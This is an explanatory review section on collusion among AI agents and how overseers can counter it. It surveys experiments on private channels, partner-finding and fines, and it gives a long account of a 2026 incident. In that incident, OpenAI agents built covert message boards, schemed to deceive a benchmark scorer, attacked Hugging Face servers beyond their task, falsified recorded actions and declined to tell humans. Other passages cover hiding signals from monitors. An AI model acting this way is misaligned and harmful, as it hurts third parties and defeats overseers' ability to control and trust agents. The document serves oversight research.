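Unlike the experiments above, *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a team with a shared task. The agents divide up software tasks, schedule meetings or manage patients and supplies in hospitals. Each task has a numerical score for the whole team, so the researchers can measure collusion by its effect on that score as well as by what the agents say.

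Their measure uses regret, the difference between what an agent earned and the most it could have earned given what everyone else did. The coalition's advantage is

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition.

If two colluding agents each end up 1 point below their best possible result, while the others average 3 points below theirs, the coalition's advantage is 2. Agents can get lucky without colluding, so the researchers compared each result with the same team's result when it had only a public channel. The language model GPT-5.4 also read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

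In the main experiment, which covered 19 models, the researchers gave two agents in each team a private channel. In the unprompted condition, these two agents' instructions stayed the same and did not hint that they should collude. In the prompted condition, the researchers told them to maximize their joint reward.

| Change from a team with no private channel | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
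| Models whose coalition gained any advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

About half of the 19 models would show some increase by chance even if the channel had no effect, so the 11 that did so unprompted are close to what chance would produce. The average gain in advantage across all 19 models was not statistically significant. The average collusion rating did rise significantly, by 0.51 points, but this does not necessarily mean that agents were plotting, because a rating of 2 stands for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one unprompted example, an agent only said which task it would take and asked its partner to choose another to avoid duplicating work.

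The evidence is somewhat stronger for one model, GPT-4.1 mini. Nakamura and colleagues tested it on 50 versions of the task and found that the private channel significantly increased the coalition's advantage. But they chose this model because its earlier results had been high, and they call the finding exploratory.

Agents instructed to collude often failed to carry out their plans, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Kimi-K2 agents planned together but gained little, even when they could choose their tasks first. More aggressive instructions, which encouraged deception, worked less well than a simple request to maximize the pair's reward. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while those made up only of departments often could not.

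The private channel let two agents communicate without the rest of the team seeing, so the experiment comes close to testing the effect of monitoring. However, the channel also gave them more opportunity to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. Giving the pair an additional public channel of the same size would help separate them.

### Would an agent accept an offer to collude?

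In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents choose whether to have secret tools rather than simply giving them the tools. They offered agents in two competitive games either a secret channel or secret strategic advice to share with one partner, and said openly that this would be unfair to the others. Agents could refuse without penalty. An agent that accepted chose a partner, who also had to agree.

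The smallest models received each offer 500 times and the others 100 times. Ten of the 12 models accepted both offers at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. Their answers changed when the researchers described the same tools in neutral terms and left out the unfairness.

| Acceptance rate | Channel, unfairness stated | Channel, neutral wording | Advice, unfairness stated | Advice, neutral wording |
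|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |

Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an openly unfair offer would not necessarily refuse the tool itself. They always count refusal as the right response, which seems harsh for the neutral offers, since an agent might reasonably accept a tool when not told that it harms anyone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused too broadly, turning down fair tools that were available to every player, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted them every time.

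These agents were not told to collude, but most were told to maximize their survival and points. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100 to 14 percent, although it still always accepted the channel. All eight open-weight models answered as before. For some models, the apparent willingness to collude came partly from following their assigned goal.

Many proposed alliances never formed because agents chose a partner that refused. When GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice, it picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 97 percent of the time, and Claude always declined, so only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. Mixing in a model that refuses may reduce collusion, at least as long as other agents can't tell which partners are willing.

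Four small open-weight models then played the games. Those with the tools coordinated against the other players and gained a lasting lead in points. The comparison with games without tools covers only three random seeds. The victims were rival players, not an overseer, so accepting the offer did not require an agent to act against the people who had set its task.

### Finding a partner in an open discussion

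Outside an experiment, agents willing to coordinate against their overseers may have no one to introduce them. An agent looking for a partner has to reveal something about its intentions, and the wrong listener may report it. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) placed two agents with a hidden role among ordinary colleagues on a simulated software project. All messages were public, and another language model read them as the overseer. Neither agent knew which agents, or how many, shared its role. To succeed, each had to name the other within 15 rounds.

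The researchers told these agents their role and their goal of finding a partner, so the experiment does not test whether agents would look for one without being told to. In some trials, the researchers also gave the agents guidance on how to signal. Each figure below comes from 30 trials.

| Share of trials in which the two found each other | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no guidance | 70% | 43% | 37% |
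| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with guidance | 93% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with guidance | 90% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1, with guidance | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 6% | 3% |

Without guidance, only Gemini did better than chance. The other two models' private notes suggest that Claude often held back because it might be detected, and that GPT-5.1 mostly waited for its partner to make the first move. With guidance, Claude did about as well as Gemini or better, so its earlier failures came more from its choices than from a lack of ability. A test that only records whether a model colludes by default would miss this ability.

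According to Kaushik and colleagues, the colluders succeeded because a prospective partner may need only a hint to respond, while an overseer needs stronger evidence to act. Messages between these two thresholds can bring colluders together without giving the overseer grounds to intervene. No ordinary colleague reported anyone in these trials. Automated overseers caught between 17 and 45 percent of the pairs that succeeded without guidance, depending on the overseer, when they wrongly flagged 5 percent of ordinary agents.

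Group size had a large effect. Without guidance, Gemini's success fell by almost half when the group grew from three agents to seven. But the agents only had to identify a partner, not agree on a plan, carry it out or resist a reward for betraying each other.

### Comparisons that are still missing

None of the studies here varied the reaction lag of LLM agents alone. In Keppo and colleagues' market, a run of 1,000 rounds took roughly two to three days, or three to four minutes a round. A faster model would not have changed the agents' incentives, because the market waited for every agent to answer. A test of speed would have to keep prices fixed for one, two or three rounds at a time, as Bigoni and colleagues did with students, or let the market keep running while the agents generate their answers.

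Such a test would be most informative with noisy prices. None of these studies tested whether language models exploit each new price more fully than the students did, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz's theory requires. If they do, speed could protect the overseer in some settings, but it probably would not if they are as forgiving as the students were.

The evidence on transparency has similar gaps. Keppo and colleagues hid prices from one agent but not from both, and did not compare a log that names each agent with one that gives only totals. Testing the effect of readable code would require the same agents to play a single round with their partner's code hidden, partly visible and fully visible. In the closest experiment, Kundu and colleagues told models how similar their partner was but did not let them inspect it.

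Finally, no agent in the studies of private channels, offers and partner-finding could earn a reward by reporting its partner to an overseer. These studies test whether agents are willing and able to start colluding, but not whether a pact would survive once one member could gain by breaking it, which is what the calculations about δ, reaction lag and monitoring are meant to predict.

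## What happened when OpenAI's agents found one another in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and for several days they worked together to cheat on a test. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to collude and, unlike in most of the experiments with language models, nobody had put them together or given them a channel.

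OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the most detailed account of how the agents cooperated. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day.

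### An impossible test and a shared message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each had to use one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data, called the flag. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved this way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

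OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in a store of software packages that they all used, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

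Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained without solving the task, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with it. OpenAI had set up no such check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had, so their later cooperation gained them nothing.

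### Joining the attack

The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find information about the scorer. Early on 11 July, one of them found a way to extract data from the company's servers and told the others. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. The share of these agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent, though some may have helped only briefly.

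The investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their apparent motives. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
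| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and OpenAI says some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

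A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

These agents did not report spontaneously, but unlike the agents in the silence-or-report game, they were offered no reward for reporting and had no obvious channel for it. Their silence therefore doesn't show whether the arrangement would have lasted if they had been given an incentive to break it.

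### Who was reading the messages

OpenAI could also have read the message board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a file it needed. An internal team noticed message board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert found agents using the package store as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and the agents had a new board about a day after the tests resumed.

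Monitoring was good, but oversight was poor because the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages meant, even though the agents and their overseers had access to the same board. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. A definition of collusion that requires secrecy might exclude much of what they did, since they coordinated in messages people could have read.

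OpenAI was also much slower than the agents. The agents went from running their first commands on Hugging Face's servers to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came six days later, on 19 July. These times do not measure the reaction lag Δ between agents. Speed helped the agents here because they could recruit one another and act before OpenAI responded.

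### Assignments and signed messages

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of the board's total while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to other agents. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

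The agents also developed rules for sharing files and machines. They could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One team had agreed that only one member would write to a shared location. When the file there disappeared and that member stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The designated writer later returned and thanked it.

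The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead. Other agents overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause.

Some conventions, such as personal mailboxes, spread by imitation. The first agent to set one up received no messages in it. A second agent had the same idea about five hours later, apparently independently, and another copied the practice about eight hours after that. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent some 19,500 messages through mailboxes. This is coordination in the narrow sense, since no agent had a reason to abandon the shared system.

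Agents treated one another's approval as permission, so a peer could restrain an agent or push it further. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited objections. Another vetoed the email because it amounted to social engineering, and the first agent dropped the plan. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent paused because it doubted it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on.

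Such orders were easy to fake, because anyone could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted action. Soon afterwards, an agent introduced digital signatures. It published a cryptographic key and signed its messages with a matching secret key, so others could check that the messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys that day, all within about two and a half hours, and they signed 429 messages.

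A signature linked a message to earlier ones from the same key, but nothing proved who had first claimed the name. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

In the theory of repeated games, knowing who did what helps colluders because it lets them punish one member without punishing everyone. The agents, however, seem to have wanted signatures so that they would know whose instructions to follow. One planned to sign only high-stakes approvals and acknowledgements.

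### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk its own score. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could watch its own scoring. Agents began leaving behind small programs to post information about the scorer to the board. A faulty program could ruin the agent's score, and the agent would never see what its program had revealed. One of these experiments, which several other agents helped prepare, showed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

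Other agents tried to bring down the software they were supposed to attack, hoping that the system would replace it with an easier version that the group had built. If this didn't work, they would almost certainly fail their task. One received approval on condition that it accept "permadeath". In a separate experiment, an agent agreed to try something that might permanently crash its run. It never reported back, and the others warned against repeating the attempt.

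The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. The recruiters also looked for agents that considered themselves "poisoned", meaning they had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One such agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had nothing to lose and that the result "saves hundreds". The agent decided to keep its promise, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. Another agent had a very large budget left but gave in after others urged it to go ahead, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

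At least one agent put its own task ahead of the group. The agent that had invented the programs for observing the scorer deleted its own program minutes before submitting. It judged that the group already had enough evidence and that the risk to its own task was too high.

### A second message board on a German wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported a separate case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had posted about 18,000 messages to a little-used German wiki. They used 3,700 names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

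Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, explains that the agents had to look up information online and were supposed to have read-only access to web pages. They used the wiki mainly to help one another with the task. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, adds that the agents seemed to be working under a time limit and left answers for others to use.

The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. That week they noticed a human moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The moderator was not their overseer, but their response shows that they could adapt together when someone tried to remove their channel.

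It is unclear how so many agents found the same obscure site. Willison suggests training may have taught the model where to look. Each agent would then have already known the meeting place, which would have removed the problem most models failed to solve in Kaushik and colleagues' partner-finding experiment. Independent researchers later said they had found activity on at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) also describes volunteers who kept finding new sites.

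### Why the agents cooperated

The threat of punishment in later rounds explains little of this behaviour, though some facts fit that explanation. Agents kept the same names for days and pressed one another to honour commitments, and one offered to run a process for another agent if it did the same in return. But Wijk and colleagues found that such trades were rare. Their examples include pressure on reluctant agents but no punishment of those that refused.

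Punishment also can't deter an agent that is about to stop running, because its discount factor is close to 0, well below the 1/3 needed to sustain silence in the running example. Yet the board's founder passed on its notes so that a successor with more budget could take over, and the programs that reported on the scorer did so only after their creators had finished. On the wiki, an agent that had completed its task could gain nothing from the answers it left for others.

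A shared aim fits more of the evidence. Most agents on the board had impossible tasks, and one general way of deceiving the scorer would have helped them all. Their situation was closer to a coordination problem than to a dilemma, and an agent lost almost nothing by sharing a discovery. A shared aim would explain why nearly all the agents that joined the attack wanted information about the scorer, and why they joined so quickly once one agent had found a way in.

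Although the agents shared an aim, each still had an incentive to let others do the work, because it could have read the board, contributed nothing and used whatever cheat the others found. The investigators did not notice agents doing this, but agents did prefer work that would also help with their own task. Some helped with tasks that were not theirs, and some gave up their own chance of passing.

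About 95 percent of the agents ran on the same internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because similar models with similar tasks already shared much of the context. Two agents also independently invented the same mailbox system, which fits this explanation.

Copies of an agent can cooperate because they have the same inclinations, or because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will do. The first explanation fits the incident better, because in the reasoning that the investigators quote, agents appeal to their peers, fairness and the good of the collective, but not to the idea that their copies would choose as they did.

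If copies of one model tend to react alike to the same messages, a participation rate of over 90 percent among 533 agents is closer to one observation of that model's disposition than to hundreds of independent decisions.

That disposition may have come from training. OpenAI trained the main model for persistence and for collaboration among agents. In some training tasks, agents can delegate work to one another, and OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began when models extended this habit to settings where they were meant to work alone. This would explain why agents took on open jobs with little thought for their own benefit, and why they obeyed strangers, as when one reasoned, "We should obey collective."

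The main model had also been in training while earlier message boards existed, so it may have learned directly that they were useful. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. But attempts to probe the surrounding systems also increased over that run, so the trend doesn't show how much collaboration training contributed. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, which suggests that agents may create them without OpenAI's particular training.

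Finally, many agents thought they had little left to lose. This fits the choice of volunteers, but it explains only why they had little reason to refuse. A purely selfish agent with no chance of passing would not care whether it helped, and one with any chance would refuse.

A small concern for others is enough to change that. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of passing its own task, an experiment would end that chance but let *B* other agents pass on average, and the agent gives each of their successes a weight *w* relative to its own. It should volunteer when

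*wB* ≥ *p*.

If the agent believes the result would save 200 others, even a weight of 0.001 makes the sacrifice worthwhile whenever *p* is 20 percent or less. The same rule explains why the other agent deleted its program, because that agent expected to pass and thought the extra information was worth little.

A combination of these explanations fits the facts best. The shared aim gave the agents something to work on together, and because they believed they had already failed, they saw little to lose by taking risks. Their willingness to help one another for nothing in return most likely came from a disposition shared by copies of the model, and training to collaborate is a plausible source of that disposition.

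### Limits of the evidence

Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the main board during the period they studied. But most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, so the researchers cannot show how the tens of thousands of other agents would have behaved if they had found it.

The transcripts were often millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the agents reading the transcripts lied but could not rule it out. The investigators also had no time to check the table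 of motives in detail.

In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The cases investigators found were small and obvious, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and agreed on its questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI withheld some details about how it trained the main model. The investigators write that while drafting they were aware of the need to keep good relations with AI companies, but that they stand by their conclusions.

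The incident also had no comparison group. Nobody ran the same setup with solvable tasks, with a mix of unrelated models, with a model that had no collaboration training, or with a reward for reporting. OpenAI later varied the agents' instructions and surrounding software in a related test, but the test measured attacks on infrastructure, not cooperation.

Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply, but so many ordinary agents had also stopped that the fall does not show how much the group depended on its coordinators.

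For now, outside researchers cannot run the missing comparisons on the main model. The investigators never had access to it, and OpenAI has since deactivated it and closed it to research.

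## What an overseer can change, and how it has worked in tests

In the experiments on private channels and partner-finding, no agent had anything to gain by reporting. An overseer can reward agents for reporting, and can also change what they see, how fast they act and whom they work with. Researchers have tested only some of these measures on AI agents, mainly fines and detection.

### Rewards for reporting

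Suppose the overseer pays an extra 2 to an agent that reports while its partner stays silent. Reporting then earns 5 instead of 3, and silence is sustainable only when

δ ≥ (5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = 3/5.

Without the reward, a δ of 1/3 was enough. Fast agents still exceed the higher threshold easily. In the earlier example where the overseer ended the interaction every 10 hours on average, agents that responded within ten seconds had a δ of 0.9997.

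A one-off payment works better against such agents, because the partner cannot take it back by responding. Each agent expects to earn 20 from the cover-up before the overseer intervenes, so a payment of 20 makes reporting worthwhile at any reaction speed. If the overseer intervened every 5 hours, 10 would be enough.

Agents might respond to a reward by bribing one another. Jean Tirole analysed this problem in 1986, using a model in which a supervisor watches a worker for an employer. The supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it, and the worker may bribe the supervisor to hide it. A contract is collusion-proof if the supervisor gains at least as much by revealing the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it.

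In the silence-or-report game, an agent loses 3 when its partner reports it, so it would offer up to 3 to prevent that. The partner gives up 1 plus the reward by staying silent, so a reward above 2 makes reporting better than taking any bribe the agent would offer. AI agents may have no money, but they can bribe one another by doing each other's work or sharing a computing budget.

A reward also gives agents a reason to stage violations. One breaks a rule, the other reports it, and they share the proceeds. If the reward *R* is above 2, the pair earns more by staging a violation (2 + *R*) than by staying silent (4). Fining the reported agent makes staging less profitable but raises the bribe that agent would offer.

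If agents could trade favours freely and stage violations at no cost, no mix of rewards and fines would prevent both bribery and staging. A report would have to leave the pair with at least 4 to deter bribes, but with no more than the 0 they get without a violation to deter staging. Rewards can therefore work only if agents find such deals difficult. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort later studied one reason they might, which is that colluders who hide information from each other may struggle to agree on terms. Agents that can read each other's code would have less trouble agreeing.

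### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities reward firms for reporting cartels mainly by waiving their fines. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo has argued for also paying the first firm that confesses, using the other firms' fines. Massimo Motta and Michele Polo found that leniency can also encourage cartels, because a firm that expects a reduced fine has less to fear from joining one. Limiting leniency to the first firm that confesses reduces this problem, because the members cannot all count on it.

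If the overseer takes the reward of 2 from the reported agent instead of paying it from its own budget, the threshold for δ stays at 3/5. But a betrayed agent then gets −3, so misplaced trust does more harm. At δ = 0.9, an agent would stay silent only if it thought its partner was at least 17 percent likely to keep the pact, compared with 6 percent if the overseer paid the reward itself.

Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that insures the first pricing agent to break a cartel. If its rivals retaliate by cutting their own prices, the platform makes up the lost revenue. Retaliation then no longer deters agents from breaking the cartel, and in Banerjee's model the platform never has to pay.

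Several features of human leniency programmes may not carry over to AI agents, according to Idowu and colleagues, whose survey is conceptual and tests none of the measures it maps:

- A human informant can produce documents or testimony, but an agent's account may be hard to verify, and agents could file false reports against competitors.
- Leniency relies on the threat of later punishment, which loses its force if a developer can copy, reset or slightly modify the punished agent.
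- An agent that has learned to collude by trial and error may have no internal representation of having done so, and thus nothing to confess.
- Colluding agents may learn to recognize those that report and exclude them from later deals.

The first problem is smaller when the overseer keeps good logs, because the reporting agent then only has to say where to look. In the 2026 incident, the evidence was already on OpenAI's servers. A visible reporting channel would be an easy first step, since some of the agents that considered telling a human saw no way to do it.

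Harsher penalties can also make reports less useful. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person who may abuse several potential accusers. If the punishment is large relative to the benefit of the crime, an offender who has abused one has more reason to leave the others alone. Each accuser is more willing to speak if others do too, but a real victim now expects the others to have nothing to report. Reports can then become almost uninformative, and crime becomes more likely. One remedy in the model is a milder punishment.

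### Hiding that anyone reported

A reporter has less to fear if its partner cannot tell that it reported. Chassang and Padró I Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study an overseer that relies on a potential informant, whom the offender can threaten with retaliation if the overseer intervenes. If the overseer intervenes after every report and never otherwise, each intervention reveals that the informant reported, and the threat keeps the informant quiet. The overseer should therefore sometimes intervene without a report and sometimes ignore one.

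Suppose both agents see the overseer's inspections and report in every round after the first one. The overseer inspects in 60 percent of rounds with a report (*q* = 0.6 in the notation used for noisy alarms) and 20 percent of rounds without one (*f* = 0.2). The table shows the lowest δ at which the agents can sustain silence, ignoring any direct loss to them from inspections.

| | No reward | Reward of 2 |
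|---|---|---|
| Partner always learns of a report | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Partner notices one report in four | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Overseer blurs its response | 0.63 | 0.94 |

A reward and a blurred response work much better together than alone, provided the partner cannot see the payment. Even 0.94 would not stop agents that react within seconds, so an overseer would still need a large one-off reward to deter them. The drawback of blurring is that, in this example, the overseer leaves 40 percent of reports without a prompt response and inspects many teams that nobody has reported.

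An earlier version of the paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), offers a rule of thumb for introducing such a policy. The overseer should first get informants to speak up and then strengthen enforcement, without changing how much an inspection reveals about whether someone reported. For example, it might begin by inspecting after 15 percent of reports and in 5 percent of other rounds, and later move to 60 and 20 percent. At both stages, an inspection is three times as likely after a report.

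With two agents, the overseer can hide whether there was a report but not who made it, because an agent that did not report knows that only its partner could have. In a larger team, the overseer can also hide who made the report.

### Tests of fines and training penalties

An overseer that can detect collusion itself does not have to wait for reports. In 2023, Foxabbott and colleagues proposed ways to modify a game to counter collusion among learning agents, and presented theoretical and experimental support for three of them. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning agents paid a penalty when their prices exceeded the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero.

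*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested fines on language models. Two simulated firms decided how much of two goods to produce, and could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one good. Some runs had no rules. Others had a written ban on collusion in the firms' instructions. In the rest, a program checked public market data for signs of collusion and applied published sanctions: a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of a round's profit, then suspension. Firms could return to good standing. Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of three models.

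| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforced sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues design the sanctions around a simple condition. The probability of a sanction multiplied by its expected cost should be at least as large as the gain from collusion:

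*pS* ≥ Δ*π*.

If an agent gained a payoff of 2 per round by staying silent and the overseer caught it in one round out of ten, the sanction would have to be at least 20 to offset that gain.

The experiment shows that enforcement can change what language models do, but it probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere. The collusion score used two of the quantities that triggered fines, market concentration and specialization, so firms could have improved their score by avoiding those patterns while still restricting output in some other way. Profits fell by 16 percent, partly because of the fines themselves. Agents also kept breaking the rules, with sanctions in 81 of the 90 runs and an average of nearly five fines per run. Markets also have a known competitive outcome to compare against, whereas an overseer of a software team has no equivalent figure for how often an honest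 reviewer should approve a colleague's code.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* targets the threat of punishment that sustains collusion. Sivachandran and Paleja penalize a learning agent based on how much its behavior changes depending on whether its rival has defected or cooperated. The penalty is largest for an agent that follows grim trigger and zero for one that ignores its rival's past actions.

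They add a second step because two agents that never retaliate could still both settle on the monopoly price. This step inserts made-up experiences into training, in which an agent undercuts its rival and escapes punishment. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is full collusion, the combination reduced Q-learning agents' average score from 0.88 to less than 0.01. The penalty alone worked only partly, and the made-up experiences alone had hardly any effect. In a market where firms choose quantities, showing agents a noisy version of their rival's output also worked only partly on its own, but the combination reduced collusion to zero.

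The mathematical guarantee covers only two players and only pacts enforced by punishment. The method also requires control over how the agents learn. Its main drawback would be weaker teamwork, since honest agents also need to respond when a colleague does careless work. Sivachandran and Paleja reply that the designer chooses which actions count as defection, so the penalty can target harmful coordination. To make that choice, the designer must know in advance what harmful coordination looks like.

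Penalties can also push collusion into forms that are harder to see. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Liu (2026) had agents learn to communicate through a fixed set of symbols in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Other programs tried to decode the symbols. When the messages looked suspicious, the system penalized the agents, withheld rewards and eventually scrambled their code.

Under this regime, the observers' average accuracy rose from 0.858 to 0.938, but the agents' joint reward did not change significantly. Liu concludes that oversight changed the signalling but did not end it. The agents' common symbols became fully predictable, while rare symbols could still carry hidden messages. The study covers only five training seeds, and it is inconsistent about whether a fixed set of observers, without the adaptive penalties, lowered the joint reward by a statistically significant amount.

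### Limiting what agents see of one another

Auctions and antitrust remedies offer models for restricting information. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price without immediate detection. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission had container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding future prices. An overseer could similarly show each AI agent a different part of the environment, report only totals and give agents changing pseudonyms.

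In theory, showing agents only totals helps because it makes it hard for them to identify who broke a pact. The closest test on language models is the pricing experiment by Keppo and colleagues, in which prices rose less when one agent could not see its rival's prices.

Restricting agents' access to each other's records has two drawbacks. Agents on a shared project use those records to divide up work and find mistakes. They also cannot report violations they never see, so a measure that makes it harder for colluders to monitor each other can also make honest agents less able to report them. An overseer might partly avoid these problems by keeping the full log for itself and showing each agent only the entries its task requires.

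An overseer can also hide which model a peer runs on, since agents that recognize a copy of themselves may expect it to behave as they do. But writing style can reveal the model. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* deals with models that favour their own output when they should judge it neutrally. Altering the text reduced superficial self-preference, but the bias could be hard to eliminate. Paraphrasing might also remove details that a reviewer needs, particularly in code.

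### Slowing agents down

Limiting how often agents can act weakens a pact between them if they see one another's actions exactly. But if they see only a continuous, noisy signal of those actions, the limit can strengthen the pact, because slower agents have more evidence for each decision.

Before imposing a delay, an overseer would therefore need to know how clearly agents can observe one another. Delays also make AI agents less useful, since much of their value comes from speed.

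Delaying only the reported agent avoids this problem. The overseer could suspend that agent's messages and permissions as soon as a report arrived, which would postpone retaliation without slowing anyone else. With interventions every 10 hours on average and no reward, the delay would have to last about 11 hours to break the pact, assuming the reporter kept earning 3 an hour during it. A one-off reward would shorten the delay needed. But an agent could use false reports to disable its rivals, so the overseer would need to check reports quickly. Nobody seems to have tested such a delay on LLM agents.

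### Changing partners, memories and models

Suppose agents receive a new partner after each round with probability *m*, and the new partner does not know their past. A reporter escapes further punishment at the first change, so silence requires

δ(1 − *m*) ≥ 1/3.

If partners change after half of all rounds, δ must be at least 2/3. If they change after two-thirds of rounds or more, no δ below 1 is high enough.

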